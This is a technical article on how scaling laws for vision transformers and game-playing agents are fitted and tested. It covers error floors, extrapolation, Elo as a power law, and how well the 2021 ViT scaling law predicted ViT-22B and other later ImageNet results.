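# How well scaling laws for vision models and game-playing agents predicted larger systems

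## How scaling laws are fitted and how their forecasts are checked

A scaling law is a formula that gives a machine-learning system's performance as a function of the resources used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training systems of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The resource may be the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the number of training examples, or compute, which means the number of arithmetic operations that training takes or, more loosely, the processor time. Scaling laws are mainly used to forecast a large training run's score from the results of small runs, which cost far less.

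In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained strong models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on random subsets of the data. Each subset was about twice as large as the one before, and the sizes spanned a factor of 100 to 1,000. Error fell as a power of the number of training examples, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, a slower decline than the −0.5 or −1 that theorists had long expected. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used such curves to calculate how much data would be needed to reach a target error.

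### Three kinds of system and how researchers score them

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, an image model built from the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The model cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and processes the vectors as tokens, the way a language model processes words. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 14-pixel patches becomes 256 tokens. The design has little knowledge of images built in. After training on 1.3 million images, it scored a few points below older convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters. It overtook them only after training on 14 to 300 million images.

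Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns the image into a vector and another does the same for the text. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The team trained eight models over a nearly 100-fold range of compute and found that performance on other tasks changed smoothly with compute.

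*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search then follows the promising moves several steps ahead and produces better move probabilities than the network alone. The program starts from random play and uses no human games. It plays against itself using this search, and training adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and the results of the games.

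Models in the two image families are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first choice matches the label, and top-1 error is the share for which it doesn't. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's first five guesses, is much higher. The best CLIP model of 2021 had 76.2% top-1 and 95% top-5 accuracy. Most large models are first trained on a larger collection instead of ImageNet. Researchers call performance on that pre-training task upstream and performance on later tasks downstream. The two can move in opposite directions. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) found a training setting that made their models worse upstream and better downstream.

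A pre-trained model can be turned into an ImageNet classifier in several ways, and each gives a different accuracy. In fine-tuning, researchers continue training the whole model on the labelled images. In 10-shot linear evaluation, they freeze the model and fit only a linear classifier to its features, using ten labelled images per class. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fitted this classifier by least squares, which has an exact solution and takes so little compute that they could use it for quick checks when fine-tuning would have taken too much. Zero-shot classification uses no labelled images. CLIP turns each class name into a vector and predicts the class whose vector is closest to the image's. Radford and colleagues put the names in short phrases and averaged over many phrasings, which raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average across 36 data sets, about as much as using four times the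 compute. A forecast of zero-shot accuracy therefore holds only for a given way of writing the class names.

Games need another measure, because an agent's results depend on its opponents. The standard one is the Elo rating from chess. If player i has rating r_i and player j has rating r_j, the expected score of i against j, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

S_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

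A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding a constant to every rating in a pool doesn't change the expected scores. This let Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, set perfect play, meaning play that no opponent can improve on, at zero. He also noted that the system's main weakness is its assumption that strength is transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, where it isn't, Elo ratings carry no information. Silver and colleagues remarked that frequent draws in high-level chess compress its Elo scale compared with shogi or Go.

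### The power law

The simplest scaling law for error is a power law,

E = a·C^(−b),

where E is the error, C the compute, and a and b are positive constants that come out of the fit. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log E = log a − b·log C. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −b, which is why papers on scaling laws draw their figures that way. The converse holds as well, as Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show by integration: if the slope on logarithmic axes stays constant over some range, the relation over that range is a power law.

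Small differences in the fitted exponent, b, lead to very large differences in the resources needed to reduce error. Halving the error requires 2^(1/b) times as much of the resource. In the range of exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured, that means about seven times as much data at the steep end and about 20,000 times as much at the shallow end.

Elo hides a power law of its own. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired contests, gives every player a positive strength γ and sets the expected score to

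S_i = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j).

If r = 400·log10 γ, then 10^((r_j − r_i)/400) equals γ_j/γ_i, and the two formulas for S_i are the same. Now suppose that rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by m points for every tenfold increase, so that r = k + m·log10 C. Then

γ = 10^(r/400) = 10^(k/400) · C^(m/400),

which is a power law in compute with exponent α = m/400. The constant cancels in any match, and the expected score depends only on the ratio of the two players' compute: S_i = 1 / (1 + (C_j/C_i)^α). With a slope of 400 points per tenfold increase, α is 1, and an agent with twice its opponent's compute has an expected score of two thirds. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, drew attention to this identity and pointed out that earlier studies of games had plotted straight Elo lines without recognising a power law in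 them.

### Saturation at both ends

No power law of this kind can hold everywhere. Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into a region of little data, where a model does no better than the best blind guess, a middle region where the power law holds, and a last region where only irreducible error remains. Zhai and colleagues met both limits in vision transformers and used a formula with two further constants:

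E = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c.

The constant c is the error floor, the error that remains however much compute is used. It makes the curve flatten away from the straight line at high compute, which is called saturation. A floor can come from test images with wrong or ambiguous labels, which no model can predict reliably. It can also be specific to the model. When Hestness and colleagues trained translation models of one fixed size on more and more data, error levelled off, and a power law plus a constant fitted those curves to within 0.6%. In theory, such a constant is the error of a model that has run out of capacity, and a bigger model would lower it.

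The constant d corrects the formula at very low compute. As C approaches zero, the error under a plain power law grows without limit, but an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Even a program that always names the most common class gets some answers right with almost no compute. With d in the formula, the error at zero compute is a·d^(−b) + c, which is finite, and the predicted error for very small models is lower than under the plain power law.

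An agent's Elo rating has a ceiling rather than a floor, because more compute cannot raise the rating once the agent plays perfectly. Researchers know how high that ceiling is in solved games, where a program can compute the best move in every position, but not in chess or Go.

### The compute frontier

Researchers train models of many sizes for many durations and fit a curve to the best performance reached at each amount of compute, which is called the compute frontier. A single training run rarely lies on this curve. As a small model trains longer, its performance saturates, and a larger model does better with the same compute. The fitted law therefore describes performance at the best choice of model size and training duration for each amount of compute, and it applies to a new system only if its builders choose about as well.

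The quality of the frontier depends on how thoroughly researchers search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured this for small language models by varying the number of hyperparameter configurations they tried at each size. With 4 configurations per size they could see no law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and only 256 gave an accurate fit. Smaller models were harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Too little tuning will therefore tend to make the smallest models perform worse than they could, which steepens the fitted line and makes the forecast for large systems too optimistic.

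### An invented example: two curves through the same points

A made-up example shows how an error floor affects a forecast. Suppose the true law for an image model is E = 0.20·C^(−0.25) + 0.10, where E is error and C is compute in arbitrary units, so error can never fall below 10%. A researcher has runs from C = 1 to C = 100 and assumes a pure power law. The pure power law that matches the true law at both ends of that range is E = 0.30·C^(−0.132).

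| Compute C | True error (with floor) | Pure power law | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 21.2% | 22.1% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 12.0% | 8.9% | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.6% | 4.8% | 5.8 |

Within the range of the data, the curves never differ by more than about 0.9 points, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily explain. At C = 10,000 they differ by about 3 points, because the researcher predicts an error of 8.9% and the real system gets 12.0%. No budget would bring the error down to 5%, but a planner using the pure power law would estimate that about 770,000 units would be enough. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the true curve shrinks from −0.17 at C = 1 to −0.10 at C = 100 and −0.04 at C = 10,000, while the fitted straight line keeps the average slope of the observed range.

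The extrapolation factor is the useful measure of how far a forecast reaches. It is the compute (or size) of the predicted system divided by that of the largest system in the fit. In the example, it is 100 for the forecast at C = 10,000. A reported factor has to specify whether it refers to compute or size, because the two can differ. If model size and data grow in proportion, compute grows as the square of size, so a factor of 8 in parameters is a factor of 64 in compute.

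Adding a floor to the formula does not by itself fix the problem, because the data may hold almost no information about where the floor is. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law several times to independent samples of runs at 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged further out, and the estimated floors varied widely. They judge that nobody can estimate the floor reliably until the curve has begun to flatten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that a wrong floor also distorts the exponent, and recommends looking at the residuals, the gaps between each run and the curve. In the invented example, the researcher's line lies above the true curve everywhere between the two ends, and a systematic pattern like this is a sign that the formula has the wrong shape. Zhao and Ren note that even when the shape is right,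 uncertainty about the exponent widens the range of the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs.

### Backtests, advance forecasts and later models

In a backtest, researchers leave existing larger runs out of the fit, then compare the curve's predictions with the actual results. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted two rival formulas for accuracy to runs of up to 6×10^21 operations and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. Both formulas missed by less than 3 points on average. Jones instead left out large Hex boards and predicted them from small ones. A successful backtest is good evidence that the curve holds over that range of scale, for that model family and training recipe, because everything except scale stays the same. It cannot test predictions beyond the largest existing run,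 and researchers already know the results when they choose the formula, the cut-off and the runs to exclude. Trying other cut-offs, as the 2025 paper did, reduces their freedom to pick one that favours the forecast.

The choice of test data can also mislead, because a close fit on a handful of benchmarks is weak evidence of a close fit on the next one. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studied models for data in tables, checked whether results on a sample of data sets carried over to a data set outside the sample. Bringing the discrepancy below the noise of the fit took eight data sets for one metric and twenty for another.

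An advance forecast is a prediction that researchers publish before the larger system exists. Hindsight cannot influence it, so a success is stronger evidence than a success in a backtest, and a failure is hard to explain away. Such forecasts are rarer because researchers must commit to a number and someone must then pay for the run. *Predict before you train* (2026) comes close, but it published its forecasts and results together, so readers have to trust that the forecasts came first. It fitted a law for particle-physics models to runs of up to 3×10^18 operations, then trained five models with up to 113 times as much compute. The worst prediction was off by 0.66% of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A percentage of total loss can also make a law look more accurate than it is. If most of the loss is an irreducible floor, a small error in the total may be a large share of the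 part that more compute can still remove.

Often the only large system available for comparison was built later by other people, with different data, a different architecture or a better training method. This is the weakest test of the curve, because Zhai and colleagues, like most who fit such laws, claimed nothing beyond the scale and model family they had studied. The old law may have been right about the old recipe even if the new model beats the forecast, and it may have been too optimistic even if the new model matches the forecast, because a better recipe can make up the difference. The comparison does show how well the forecast predicted what the field went on to achieve, which many readers of a scaling law want to know. If a fitted curve implies that error on a benchmark cannot fall below some value, a later model with a lower error, measured the same way, also proves that the limit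 came from the recipe rather than the benchmark.

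## The 2021 scaling law for vision transformers

Before 2021, researchers mostly fitted curves of image-recognition performance against the number of training images, and they disagreed about the shape. Hestness and colleagues trained ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, on subsets of ImageNet with 1 to 800 images per class. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the networks did no better than guessing. Above that, top-1 error fell as the number of images raised to the power −0.309, and top-5 error as the number raised to the power −0.488. At those rates, halving top-1 error takes about nine times as many images, and halving top-5 error about four times as many. The team never reached an error floor on ImageNet or any other real task.

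Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, reported that performance grew logarithmically with the number of training images instead. They pre-trained a 101-layer ResNet on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images with automatically assigned labels, about 20% of them wrong, and on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Each tenfold increase in images added a roughly constant number of points to the model's scores on object detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image). For ImageNet classification they compared only two cases, and top-1 accuracy was 77.5% without JFT pre-training and 79.2% with it. They thought their result understated the value of data, because they had borrowed their training settings from work on one million images, and a single run on the full set took two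 months on 50 graphics processors.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A power law D^(−b) in the number of images D equals exp(−b·ln D), which is close to 1 − b·ln D when b·ln D is small. Over a 30-fold range of data, a power law with a small exponent is therefore close to a straight line when plotted against ln D. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) lists the paper by Sun and colleagues among the evidence for power laws. The difference matters only far outside the measured range, where a logarithmic fit eventually predicts more than 100% accuracy and a power law for error does not.

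The benefit of more data also depended on model size. Sun and colleagues found that the 300 million images improved object detection by 3 points for a 152-layer network but by only 1.87 points for a 50-layer one. They suspected that an earlier study had seen detection level off at 100 million images mainly because its networks were too small. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, reports that model size was a bottleneck in every large pre-training study it covers. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) set out to predict error from data and model size together. On ImageNet, it varied the amount of data 64-fold and the number of parameters in a ResNet-50 about 4,000-fold.

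None of these curves covered vision transformers. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted accuracy against training compute for six vision transformers, seven ResNets and five hybrids, all pre-trained on JFT-300M. The transformers reached the same accuracy as the ResNets with a quarter to half of the compute, and they "appear not to saturate within the range tried". The largest, ViT-H/14, had 632 million parameters. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that further scaling would probably help, but they did not fit a formula to predict by how much.

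### How Zhai and colleagues drew the frontier

Zhai and colleagues, a Google team that included several of the same people, supplied the formula a year later. They trained eleven vision transformers, the smallest with 5 million parameters and the two largest, g/14 and G/14, with 1 billion and 1.8 billion. The names give the size class and the patch width in pixels, so L/16 is the "large" model (303 million parameters) with 16-pixel patches. Most of the training images came from JFT-3B, a private collection of nearly 3 billion images that a semi-automatic pipeline had annotated with about 30,000 different labels. The team used the whole collection and subsets of 30 million, 300 million and 1 billion images. Before training, they removed 927,000 near-duplicates of images in the evaluation data sets.

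They measured compute in TPUv3 core-days. A core-day is one day of work by one of the two cores in Google's third-generation AI chip. The runs ranged from less than one core-day to more than 10,000. After each run, they measured ImageNet top-1 error with both 10-shot linear evaluation and fine-tuning.

To find the frontier, the team had to evaluate every model at many training durations, from 20,000 steps to several million, with 4,096 images per step. Training from scratch for each duration would have taken far more compute, so they used one long run to get results for several durations. They lowered the learning rate slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the step number, and at chosen points they brought it down to zero over a short final phase and evaluated the result. This gave a much denser set of points, but slightly lower accuracy than a schedule designed for a known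 duration.

The team then plotted error against compute for every combination of model, data set and duration, about 260 of them in the appendix's few-shot tables. A run was on the compute frontier if no run using less compute had lower error.

### The formula and its constants

Zhai and colleagues fitted the frontier with

E = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c,

where E is the error as a fraction and C is the compute in core-days. They published constants for three versions of the experiment:

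| Evaluation | Pre-training images | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | JFT-3B and its subsets | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10-shot | JFT-3B and its subsets | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 10-shot | ImageNet-21k | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 1.57 |

The constant a is the error above the floor when C + d equals 1, which for the first two rows means roughly one core-day of training. The exponent b determines how fast that error falls as compute grows. In the first two rows, ten times as much compute cuts it to a little less than half.

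The team added the floor c because their largest models made more errors than a power law alone would predict, and they concluded that even a model of infinite capacity would make some errors on ImageNet. Earlier work on generative models, which learn to produce images or text, had found a similar constant and interpreted it as the irreducible entropy of the task, the randomness that no model can predict. Zhai and colleagues noted that this interpretation doesn't apply to an error rate, but they took the constant as support for an earlier suggestion that ImageNet accuracy has a ceiling.

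The paper added d because the smallest models did better than the power law predicted, which it attributed to even a trivial program getting some images right. The generative-model study had seen no such effect. The paper suggested that the smallest model in that study was already too large to show it, or that the study's loss measure levels off only at worse performance.

The fitted values of d do not match that explanation very well. At C = 0, the 10-shot formula gives an error of 90%, far below the 99.9% expected from blind guessing among 1,000 equally common classes. The fine-tuning formula gives 139%, which is impossible. In that formula, d is 0.01 core-days, about 14 minutes on one core, and has almost no effect on any run in the study. It is safer to treat d as a correction that improves the fit near one core-day than as a measure of an untrained model's error.

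The constants give the following errors for models on the frontier. The last two rows lie well outside the range of the experiments.

| Compute (core-days) | Fine-tuning error | 10-shot error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 41.7% |
| 100 | 14.2% | 26.4% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 18.9% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.2% | 12.8% |

### What the runs showed

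Zhai and colleagues describe the relation as a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute, with saturation at both ends. The fitted 10-shot curve agrees with that description, as its slope on logarithmic axes stays between −0.17 and −0.22 from 1 to 100 core-days, then shrinks to −0.12 at 1,000 and −0.07 at 10,000. The fine-tuning curve has no comparable straight stretch because its slope shrinks steadily from −0.26 at one core-day to −0.04 at 10,000.

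To stay on the frontier, a team has to increase model size, data and compute together. With only 30 million images, the L/16 model's 10-shot error never went below about 27%, while on the larger sets it reached 19%. According to the appendix, training longer on the small set made the error worse. It reached its minimum of 27.8% after 400,000 steps and had risen to 32.8% after 4 million. With 3 billion images, the error was 18.5% at 4 million steps and still falling.

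Small models, by contrast, gained little from more data. Ti/16, with 5.5 million parameters, ended at about 48% error whether it trained on 30 million images or 3 billion. It also learned less from each image. To match L/16, it had to process nearly 100 times as many images in the 10-shot evaluation and about 20 times as many after fine-tuning.

The team then repeated the study on ImageNet-21k, a public dataset, with 1.3 to 13 million images. The same formula fitted, and they took this as evidence that the conclusions generalise. But the exponent was almost twice as large, and the floor rose from 12% to 24%, although the test images and the 10-shot procedure were the same. Models trained on JFT-3B made far fewer errors on the same test, so at least half of that 24% must come from the pre-training, and a fitted floor does not depend only on the benchmark.

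Results on other image collections were similar but fit the curve less closely. For photographs of cat and dog breeds, the curve missed some of the points, and the authors wrote in a caption that "maybe the models are not ideal or the law is not universal". On that collection, the largest model, G/14, scored 97.5% in the 10-shot evaluation, below the smaller g/14 at 97.7%.

### ViT-G/14

G/14, the largest model, trained on about 20 billion images, counting repeats. After fine-tuning, it had 90.45% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. The previous best, a convolutional network called Meta Pseudo Labels, had 90.2%, and ViT-H/14 had 88.55%. In 10-shot linear evaluation, G/14 reached 84.86%, more than 5 points above ViT-H/14, and with one labelled image per class it reached 69.52%.

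The gap between those two margins fits the formula. At 10,000 core-days the fine-tuning curve is only one point above its floor, which left little to gain, while the 10-shot curve is more than three points above its own. On ImageNet-ReaL, a version of the test set with corrected labels, G/14 was hardly better than ViT-H/14 (90.81% against 90.72%). Zhai and colleagues took this as a sign that ImageNet classification was close to saturation. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs, G/14 still beat the previous best model by 3 points.

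The memory of a single TPU core limited the size of G/14. The team simulated many model shapes to see which would fit, and chose g/14 and G/14 at that limit. They made room for models this large by changing the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, so that it stored less data, and by removing an extra token that had made the chip reserve unused memory. Nobody therefore knows whether an even larger model, trained for a shorter time, would have done better with the same compute. If so, the true frontier is lower than the fitted one at its right-hand end.

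### What the fit could forecast

In the 2021 paper, the team fitted the curve to all their runs, including the largest, and did not report a fit without G/14. They gave no predicted accuracy for any model they had not trained. Their only extrapolation was the claim that error would not go to zero.

Even so, the published constants imply that if the recipe stays the same, no amount of compute will raise ImageNet accuracy above 91% with fine-tuning or 88% in the 10-shot evaluation. Increasing compute tenfold from 10,000 core-days should reduce fine-tuning error by about 0.6 points. That is hardly more than the rounding uncertainty in c, which the paper gives to two decimals, so the fitted value could be up to half a point higher or lower.

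The floor also rests on very few runs. Operations per image multiplied by images seen gives a rough measure of compute, and by that measure only five of the 260 or so runs exceeded the longest L/16 run. Four of them are g/14 at different durations and the fifth is the single G/14 run. Their 10-shot errors, in order of compute, were 16.7%, 16.1%, 15.7%, 15.5% and 15.1%. Many curves fit such a short series. The three in this table all pass through the first and last of the five points and miss the others by less than 0.2 points:

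| Exponent b | Floor c | Forecast error at 100 times G/14's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2% | 12.6% |
| 0.2 | 12.0% | 13.3% |
| 0.5 | 14.2% | 14.3% |

The first curve is much too low at small scale, but the smaller runs rule it out only if one exponent holds over the whole range. The five large runs alone are not enough to distinguish a floor of 8% from one of 14%. Four of the five are also the same model, g/14, trained for increasing lengths of time, so part of the flattening may come from that model's limited capacity.

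The fine-tuning curve has another weakness, because Zhai and colleagues did not evaluate every model the same way. They fine-tuned the smaller models on 384-pixel images and the two largest on 518-pixel images, and higher resolution usually raises accuracy. For G/14 alone, they also averaged the parameters over fine-tuning. The 10-shot evaluation used 224-pixel images for every model, so it is the cleaner basis for a forecast.

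The law is closely tied to its training recipe, as an older model shows. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used 2,500 core-days to train ViT-H/14. The 2021 formula gives a 10-shot error of 17.2% for that much compute, but ViT-H/14's error was above 20%. The new recipe reaches 20% with about 600 core-days, so the old one needed at least four times as much compute for the same error. The improvement came partly from training on JFT-3B, which lowered error by about one point at equal scale, and partly from a much stronger penalty on large weights in the final layer during pre-training. This difference between recipes complicates any comparison between the 2021 curve and ViT-22B, the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer that Google introduced in 2023.

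## What larger vision models scored and why ImageNet error levelled off

Google trained two vision transformers larger than G/14 after the 2021 study. ViT-e (also called e/14), from 2022, has 3.9 billion parameters. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes ViT-22B, which has 21.7 billion, almost 12 times as many as G/14. Neither model came with a forecast from the 2021 curve. Testing the curve requires working out each model's compute, putting it into the formula and allowing for changes other than size.

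### How Google trained ViT-22B

ViT-22B has 48 layers, like G/14, but it represents each patch with 6,144 numbers instead of 1,664. It was trained on a version of JFT with about 4 billion images and the same roughly 30,000 labels. Training ran for 177,000 steps of about 65,000 images each, for a total of 11.6 billion images, or roughly three passes through the dataset. G/14, which is one-twelfth the size, processed about 20 billion. ViT-22B is a single run and may not lie on the compute frontier, because a smaller model trained for longer might have done better with the same compute.

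The older design also failed at this size. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the training loss fell normally at first but began to rise within 2,000 steps. The problem was in attention, the operation that sets how much weight each patch gives to the others. The raw scores behind those weights grew past 50,000, so nearly all the weight went to a single patch. Djolonga and colleagues fixed this by normalising the vectors used to compute the scores, a step missing from the models behind the 2021 curve. The same change improved results on models up to size L, and it helped more as models grew, probably because it allowed a higher learning rate.

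At the published training speed of 1,150 tokens per second per core, ViT-22B's run would have taken about 30,000 TPUv4 core-days, but the 2021 formula counts core-days on the slower TPUv3. Counting operations gives a better conversion. Both models cut an image into 256 tokens, so the work per image grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and ViT-22B needed about 11.8 times as much per image as G/14. It processed 0.57 times as many images, so it used about 6.7 times as much compute in total. G/14 took somewhat more than 10,000 TPUv3 core-days, so ViT-22B's run corresponds to about 70,000 or more.

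### ViT-22B against the 2021 curve

At 70,000 core-days, the fine-tuning formula gives an error of 9.5%, or 90.5% accuracy. ViT-22B scored 90.62%. If the true figure were 140,000 core-days, the predicted error would fall by 0.1 points.

The floor in the formula made this close match possible. A straight line on logarithmic axes through the curve's values at 10 and 1,000 core-days would have given an error of 6.5% for ViT-22B, about 3 points too low. But the match is little evidence that the rest of the curve is accurate. At 10,000 core-days the formula gives an error of 10.0%, about half a point worse than G/14's actual result, and it predicts that ViT-22B will improve on that 10.0% by 0.5 points. The actual improvement from G/14 to ViT-22B, measured the same way for both models, was 0.3 points. Guessing that ViT-22B would score the same as G/14 would also have been right to within 0.3 points.

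Djolonga and colleagues fine-tuned or re-evaluated the older models alongside their own. These are the best results for each, as top-1 accuracy in percent:

| Model | Parameters | Image width (pixels) | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L/16 | 0.3 billion | 384 | 88.60 | 80.74 | 65.73 | 78.65 |
| g/14 | 1.0 billion | 518 | 90.25 | 83.61 | 71.36 | 86.12 |
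| G/14 | 1.8 billion | 518 | 90.33 | 83.53 | 69.14 | 86.95 |
| e/14 | 3.9 billion | 560 | 90.70 | 84.38 | 72.53 | 88.44 |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 560 | 90.62 | 84.65 | 76.70 | 89.12 |

G/14's score of 90.33% is slightly below the 90.45% published in 2021 because the team cropped the test images differently. With the original image preparation, the model scored 90.47%. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier models got wrong.

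On ImageNet itself, ViT-22B scored slightly below e/14, which has less than a fifth as many parameters and whose developers had reported 90.9%. In February 2023 a Google team reported 91.1% for BASIC-L, an image-text model fine-tuned on ImageNet. This is the highest score of any model discussed here and 0.65 points above the 2021 G/14 result. It is also 0.1 points above the 91% at which the fine-tuning formula levels off, but that difference is within the rounding of the published error floor.

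The 10-shot curve would have been a harder test because it is further from its floor. It predicts an error of 13.8% for ViT-22B, or 86.2% accuracy, compared with 84.86% for G/14. The published results cannot confirm this, because Djolonga and colleagues tested 1-, 5-, 10- and 25-shot learning on 25 tasks but presented the results as charts, without a 10-shot figure for ImageNet. They noted that a larger model was no better on some of the tasks. They suspect that a classifier with 6,144 inputs overfits when it has so few labelled images and needs stronger regularisation, but they did not test this.

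### Tests on which accuracy kept rising

ViT-22B's makers also froze each model and fitted a linear classifier on its features, using all the ImageNet training images instead of ten per class. They then applied the classifier to other test sets as well. Top-1 error, in percent, was:

| Test set | G/14 | e/14 | ViT-22B | Reduction from G/14 to ViT-22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.5 | 5% |
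| ImageNet-ReaL | 9.4 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 10% |
| ObjectNet | 30.5 | 28.5 | 25.7 | 16% |
| ImageNet-A | 21.2 | 18.4 | 16.2 | 24% |
| ImageNet-R | 8.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 31% |

ImageNet-R consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the ImageNet classes. On that set, all of the gain came from the e/14 model, and the five-fold increase in parameters after it brought no further improvement. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, error was still falling at the largest size.

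ImageNet accuracy kept rising in one evaluation. The team took the pre-trained models and translated their JFT labels into ImageNet classes, without using any ImageNet training images. G/14 scored 76.6%, e/14 76.7% and ViT-22B 78.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came between e/14 and ViT-22B, where fine-tuned accuracy had stopped rising. Both evaluations used the same test images, so ViT-22B had learned something useful for classifying them that no longer shows up in a fine-tuned score near 90.6%.

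Results on tasks other than image classification were mixed. In depth estimation from a car's camera, a linear layer on frozen features had a mean squared error of 0.039 with ViT-22B and 0.053 with e/14. In video classification on the Kinetics 400 dataset, a small network on top of the frozen model reached 88.0% with ViT-22B and 86.5% with e/14. In semantic segmentation, ViT-22B did better only when labelled data were scarce. With a sixteenth of the training images of ADE20K, a standard segmentation dataset, ViT-22B scored 44.7 and G/14 scored 42.4 in mean intersection over union (the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes and expressed out of 100). With the whole training set, ViT-22B scored 54.9, slightly below G/14's 55.6.

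### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Faulty test labels may explain some of the levelling off. Each ImageNet image has one label, but many photographs show several objects, and some classes overlap. A model that answers "desk" for a picture of a desk and a computer gets no credit if the label is "computer". Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet's validation set, the images on which researchers usually test. If so, a program that always recognised the right object would still be marked wrong on about 6% of the images, which is a large part of the 9% floor in the fine-tuning formula.

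Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled ImageNet's validation images in *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, calling the new labels ReaL ("reassessed labels"). They collected candidate labels for each image from the predictions of many models, and human annotators judged which ones applied. An image can have several correct labels, and a prediction counts as right if it matches any of them. Images with no valid label are left out. The team found that recent improvements in ImageNet accuracy were considerably smaller on the new labels, and that the best models agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did.

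If faulty labels were the only thing holding ImageNet scores down, ReaL scores should have gone on rising after ImageNet scores flattened. In fact they flattened earlier:

| Model | Evaluation | ImageNet | ReaL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-L | Fine-tuned | 87.54% | 90.54% | 3.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | Fine-tuned | 88.55% | 90.72% | 2.2 |
| G/14 | Fine-tuned | 90.45% | 90.81% | 0.4 |
| e/14 | Fine-tuned | 90.9% | 91.1% | 0.2 |
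| G/14 | Linear, frozen | 88.98% | 90.60% | 1.6 |
| ViT-22B | Linear, frozen | 89.51% | 90.94% | 1.4 |
| ViT-22B with a text network | Zero-shot | 85.9% | 88.6% | 2.7 |

BiT-L is a large ResNet that Google trained before the vision transformers. From BiT-L to G/14, ImageNet error fell by 23%, and ReaL error fell by 3%. ReaL scores depended little on model size. In the fine-tuning results of Zhai and colleagues, L/16 reached 90.4% on ReaL with a sixth of G/14's parameters, and the convolutional Meta Pseudo Labels model reached 91.02%, slightly above G/14.

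Fine-tuning G/14 at higher resolution, instead of fitting a linear classifier, added 1.5 points on the original ImageNet labels but only 0.2 points on ReaL. When a model's ImageNet score rises and its ReaL score does not, the most likely reason is that the model has switched from one acceptable label to the one ImageNet's annotators chose. A model can learn the annotators' habits by fine-tuning on 1.28 million images labelled through the same process. Part of the improvement above 89% is therefore better agreement with the annotators rather than better recognition.

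ReaL scores stop near 91% either because the ReaL labels have faults of their own or because the models share a set of real mistakes. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand the remaining errors of a few top models. They used a subset of ImageNet with a different set of corrected labels, which allow several right answers per image. The best models already scored above 97% on it. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes turned out to be correct answers that the labels had missed. Human reviewers judged about 40% of them plainly wrong.

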